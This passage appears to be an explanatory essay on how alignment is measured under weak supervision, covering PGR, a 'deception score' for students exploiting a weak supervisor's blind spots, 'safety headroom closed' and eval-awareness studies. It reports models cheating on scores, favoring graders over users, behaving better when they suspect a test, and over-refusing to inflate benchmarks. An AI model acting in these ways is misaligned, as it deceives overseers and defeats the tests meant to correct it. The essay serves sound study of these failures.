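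But probes trained on the models' later layers sometimes followed the false answers, so the researchers used the earliest layer that worked nearly as well as the best one on the training task. Contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels, recovered 54% of the gap when it learned from Alice's easy questions but only 15% when it learned from all the data. Such a method is attractive mainly because it can learn from questions nobody can label, but here training on them made it worse.

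The ratio also becomes unstable when the gap between floor and ceiling is small, as the original does. On questions about capital cities, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, and the PGRs ranged from −0.93 to −8.43. On questions about authors, floor and ceiling were both about 0.64, and the PGRs ranged from 5.38 to −23.80. Mallen and colleagues kept these datasets from dominating the overall figures by averaging the ROC AUCs before dividing.

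If the test relied only on the name in the prompt, I would mainly doubt its realism. A model that misleads people for reasons of its own may not follow a simple rule, or store its knowledge where a linear probe can find it.

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt. Both ordinary questioning and methods that read the model's internals recovered it, though a single word is far simpler to hide than a plan.

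### Mistakes the supervisor can't see

Quirky models learn false answers directly. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) instead gave weakly supervised students a second goal that conflicted with the first, and looked at where the students' performance dropped.

The main task was to tell which of two responses was more harmless. A weak model supervised a stronger one, using models from the GPT-2 and OPT families and later Mistral 7B. The researchers trained each student in three ways:

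- **No conflict:** the student learns only from the weak labels.
- **Explicit conflict:** whenever the student leans toward the harmful response, an extra training term rewards it for doing so.
- **Implicit conflict:** the student also trains on 4,000 examples of helpful responses, since helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes pull in different directions.

A conflicting goal costs the student some correct answers. Yang and colleagues argue that the losses should fall first on questions that neither model knows. They count it as deception when the student loses questions that the strong model knows and the weak one doesn't, because the supervisor couldn't notice:

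deception score = lost questions that only the strong model knows / all lost questions

A "lost" question is one that the student gets right without the conflict and wrong with it. A model "knows" a question if a copy of it trained on gold labels gives the right answer a probability of at least 75%. The deception score is the fraction of lost questions that only the strong model knows. If a student loses 200 questions and 60 of them are known only to the strong model, the score is 0.3.

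In the reward modeling experiments, all the deception scores were around or above 0.2, and some were above 0.5, especially with the smallest supervisor. The scores rose as the gap between student and supervisor grew. Some of these students still beat their supervisors on harmlessness, so PGR can be positive even when the deception score is substantial.

It is less clear that the students deceived anyone, because random errors also produce a deception score. If 30% of all the questions are known only to the strong model, a student that starts missing questions at random will score about 0.3. Yang and colleagues checked this for one supervisor, GPT-2 XL, and found that the score grew faster than the share of such questions. They conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

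A simpler explanation would also fit. On questions the supervisor can't answer reliably, its labels are close to 50% or often wrong, so the student learns the correct answers less firmly. Suppose a second goal shifts every prediction ten percentage points toward the harmful response. A 55% prediction for the correct response drops to 45% and becomes wrong, while a 95% prediction drops to 85% and stays right. The losses would then be concentrated on the questions the supervisor can't answer reliably, even though the student has no information about which questions those are.

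Two further experiments are relevant but inconclusive. The pattern persisted when the students saw only which response the supervisor preferred, without its confidence, and when they trained only on labels that were both confident and correct. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that students can infer the limits of the supervisor's knowledge in subtler ways. But a student trained only on confident, correct labels has also had little training on questions the supervisor was unsure about or got wrong, so its answers to those questions may be easier to shift.

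The researchers are more cautious about students without a conflicting goal. These students also did worse than gold-trained models on questions that only the strong model knew, but the researchers say they can't fully separate deception from the effect of wrong weak labels. Training through an intermediate model reduced the deception score somewhat.

The measure is useful whatever it should be called, because someone relying on a supervised model would want to know whether its mistakes are ones the supervisor could catch.

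### Training an assistant against the reward model

Yang and colleagues used fixed pairs of responses. They did not train a model on scores for responses it wrote itself, which they left for future work. Burns and colleagues did not do this either, but they suggested directly studying how well weak reward models can align the models trained with them.

The test would give an assistant a reason to exploit a reward model's mistakes. Researchers would train the assistant to maximize the reward from a reward model that had learned from weak labels, and have trusted judges rate its responses at regular intervals. If the reward keeps rising while the judges' ratings fall, the assistant has found responses that the reward model overrates, which becomes more likely as the assistant tries more responses.

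Researchers could calculate PGR from the result by training a separate assistant against each of the three reward models. Suppose the weak supervisor, student and ceiling are 65%, 70% and 75% accurate, for a PGR of 0.5. After heavy training, the judges might accept 60%, 62% and 80% of the three assistants' responses. PGR would then be 0.1, showing that most of the student's advantage over the weak supervisor disappeared with training.

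Wen and colleagues ran a partial version of this test. They trained a chat assistant with a reward model built from unsupervised labels, and the assistant did about as well on average as one trained with human labels. This is encouraging, but the reward model hadn't learned from a weak supervisor.

### Safety headroom closed

The August 2026 study in which Claude tried to reduce misbehavior in other models kept the form of PGR but scored conduct, using a perfect score as the upper reference point. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, call the result the share of "safety headroom" closed. Several of their ten failures involve a reason to misbehave:

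| Failure | Conduct that lowers the score | Reason to misbehave |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Stating something the model privately knows to be false | Pressure in the scenario |
| Sycophancy | Abandoning the truth | The user believes something else |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions | An advantage in the scenario |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the real goal | A higher reward |
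| Hallucination | Making claims that the source doesn't support | None in particular |

Deception is the closest to the case of the accountant, while hallucination is more like an ordinary test of ability. The researchers tried to rule out a lack of ability by excluding benchmarks on which the untrained model scored below 5%, since a score that low might mean it couldn't do the task at all.

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the test questions, and couldn't use answers from a stronger model as training data. A separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, math or ability to follow instructions.

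The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. If a method closes 90%, 40% and 10%, the ordinary average is 47% but the geometric mean is 33%. If it makes any one benchmark worse, the overall score is zero. A median PGR, by contrast, can be high even if the method fails completely on a third of the tasks.

The agents improved performance on all ten failures, and the gains held up fairly well elsewhere. The top method beat the untrained model every time on a benchmark the agents never saw. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

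The strongest check was an audit with the tool Petri. An AI auditor invents new scenarios and talks to the model for up to five turns, and an AI judge scores the worst behavior in the conversation. The trained models did better for almost every type of failure and conversation length, and the researchers hadn't used these audits to choose the methods. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so the audit could have missed problems that Sonnet tends to overlook.

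The experiment with an early version of Opus 4.8 lacked this independent check. The agent optimized the Petri score itself, so the 65% result may not hold on a test the agent didn't optimize for.

The improvements may also have weakened instruction following. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. These methods still passed the check because, with only 200 test prompts, it could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Following instructions is part of doing what a supervisor wants, so these drops are a concern for a safety method.

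### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that it did 20% better on deception.

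The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts, so it partly reflects luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and improved on the untrained model, which made the agents' task easier. Chen and colleagues don't treat the human and agent results as a direct comparison either. They see them as support for a division of labor in which agents find promising methods and people refine them.

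In a fairer comparison, 30 agent runs started from a human idea, and in 30 others the agent chose its own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, fewer than the gaming in the April experiment might suggest. In 26 of the 39, the agent had rerun the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result.

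### How OpenAI measures alignment

AI companies also have to judge models that they are about to release or already use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on December 3, describes three approaches:

- **Fixed evaluations**, which test for known risks.
- **Monitoring** of models during training and internal use, along with simulations of deployment.
- **Adversarial auditing**, in which auditors deliberately try to make a model's alignment fail.

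Fixed evaluations aren't enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, and that the company's existing evaluations had missed these failures. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

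Outside organizations have also started to examine this work. In November, the research organization Transluce announced a six-week review of how well OpenAI's evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Three days later, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI. They will investigate, among other things, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their own alignment.

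Apollo Research also cites earlier joint work with OpenAI that set a grader's preferences against a user's instructions. As reinforcement learning continued, models could increasingly favor the grader. An accuracy score doesn't capture this kind of conflict. When the grader's preferences match the user's instructions, a model that serves the grader looks perfectly aligned with the user.

### Models that notice the test

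All these tests assume that a model behaves about the same when nobody is testing it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. The tasks were long, and in each one an agent came across a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide what to do.

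All six models did worse when they suspected a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the evaluation. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but a correct description of the evaluation's purpose raised its success rate substantially, and an incorrect one lowered it.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the more worrying pattern, from a small experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The task offered the model a tempting shortcut. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment.

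The two findings may be compatible. The added line mentions agent behavior, so it reveals something about the test's purpose as well as its existence, and Hsu and Arnesen found that purpose was what mattered. The two studies also used different models.

Awareness of this kind could badly distort a score such as safety headroom closed. If Fable 5.1 is the "before" model, Fable 5.2 is the "after" model and no cheating is a perfect score, the score rises from 43% to 66% without the extra sentence in the prompt, which closes 40% of the headroom. With the sentence, it rises from 47% to 93%, which closes 87%.

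### Which of PGR's defects remain

| Defect of PGR | Probes on quirky models | Deception score | Safety headroom closed | Monitoring real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result depends on a gold-trained model | Remains | Remains | Avoided | Avoided |
| Small denominators make it unstable | Remains | Remains | Reduced | Doesn't apply |
| Someone has to know the right answer | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains, since someone has to recognize a failure |
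| It gives the model no reason to misbehave | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided for several failures | Depends on the situation |
| A model could behave well only on the test | Reduced, because probes don't rely on its answers | Remains | Remains | Reduced |

Safety headroom is more stable than PGR because Chen and colleagues excluded benchmarks on which the untrained model already scored above 90%. But their benchmarks had only about 200 questions on average, so the measure is still noisy when the untrained model scores just below that cutoff. Improving from 88% to 94% closes half of the headroom, as does improving from 40% to 70%, but error in the final score alone makes that fraction uncertain by about 0.14 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

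A perfect score is also not always the right target, because a model could do very well on a jailbreak benchmark by refusing anything that sounds risky. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues therefore rejected methods that made a model refuse harmless requests more often.

PGR still has one advantage over safety headroom, in that the training labels contain a weaker supervisor's mistakes. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because benchmarks can score them without fallible human judgment, while PGR was designed for situations where that judgment fails.

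To separate alignment from elicitation, researchers could plant security holes in code and train a student model on labels from a supervisor that misses many of them. They could then ask the student to review new code in two settings, one neutral and one where it earns a higher reward for approving the code. The neutral setting would show which holes the student can find. The score would be the share of those holes that it still reports when approving the code earns a higher reward.
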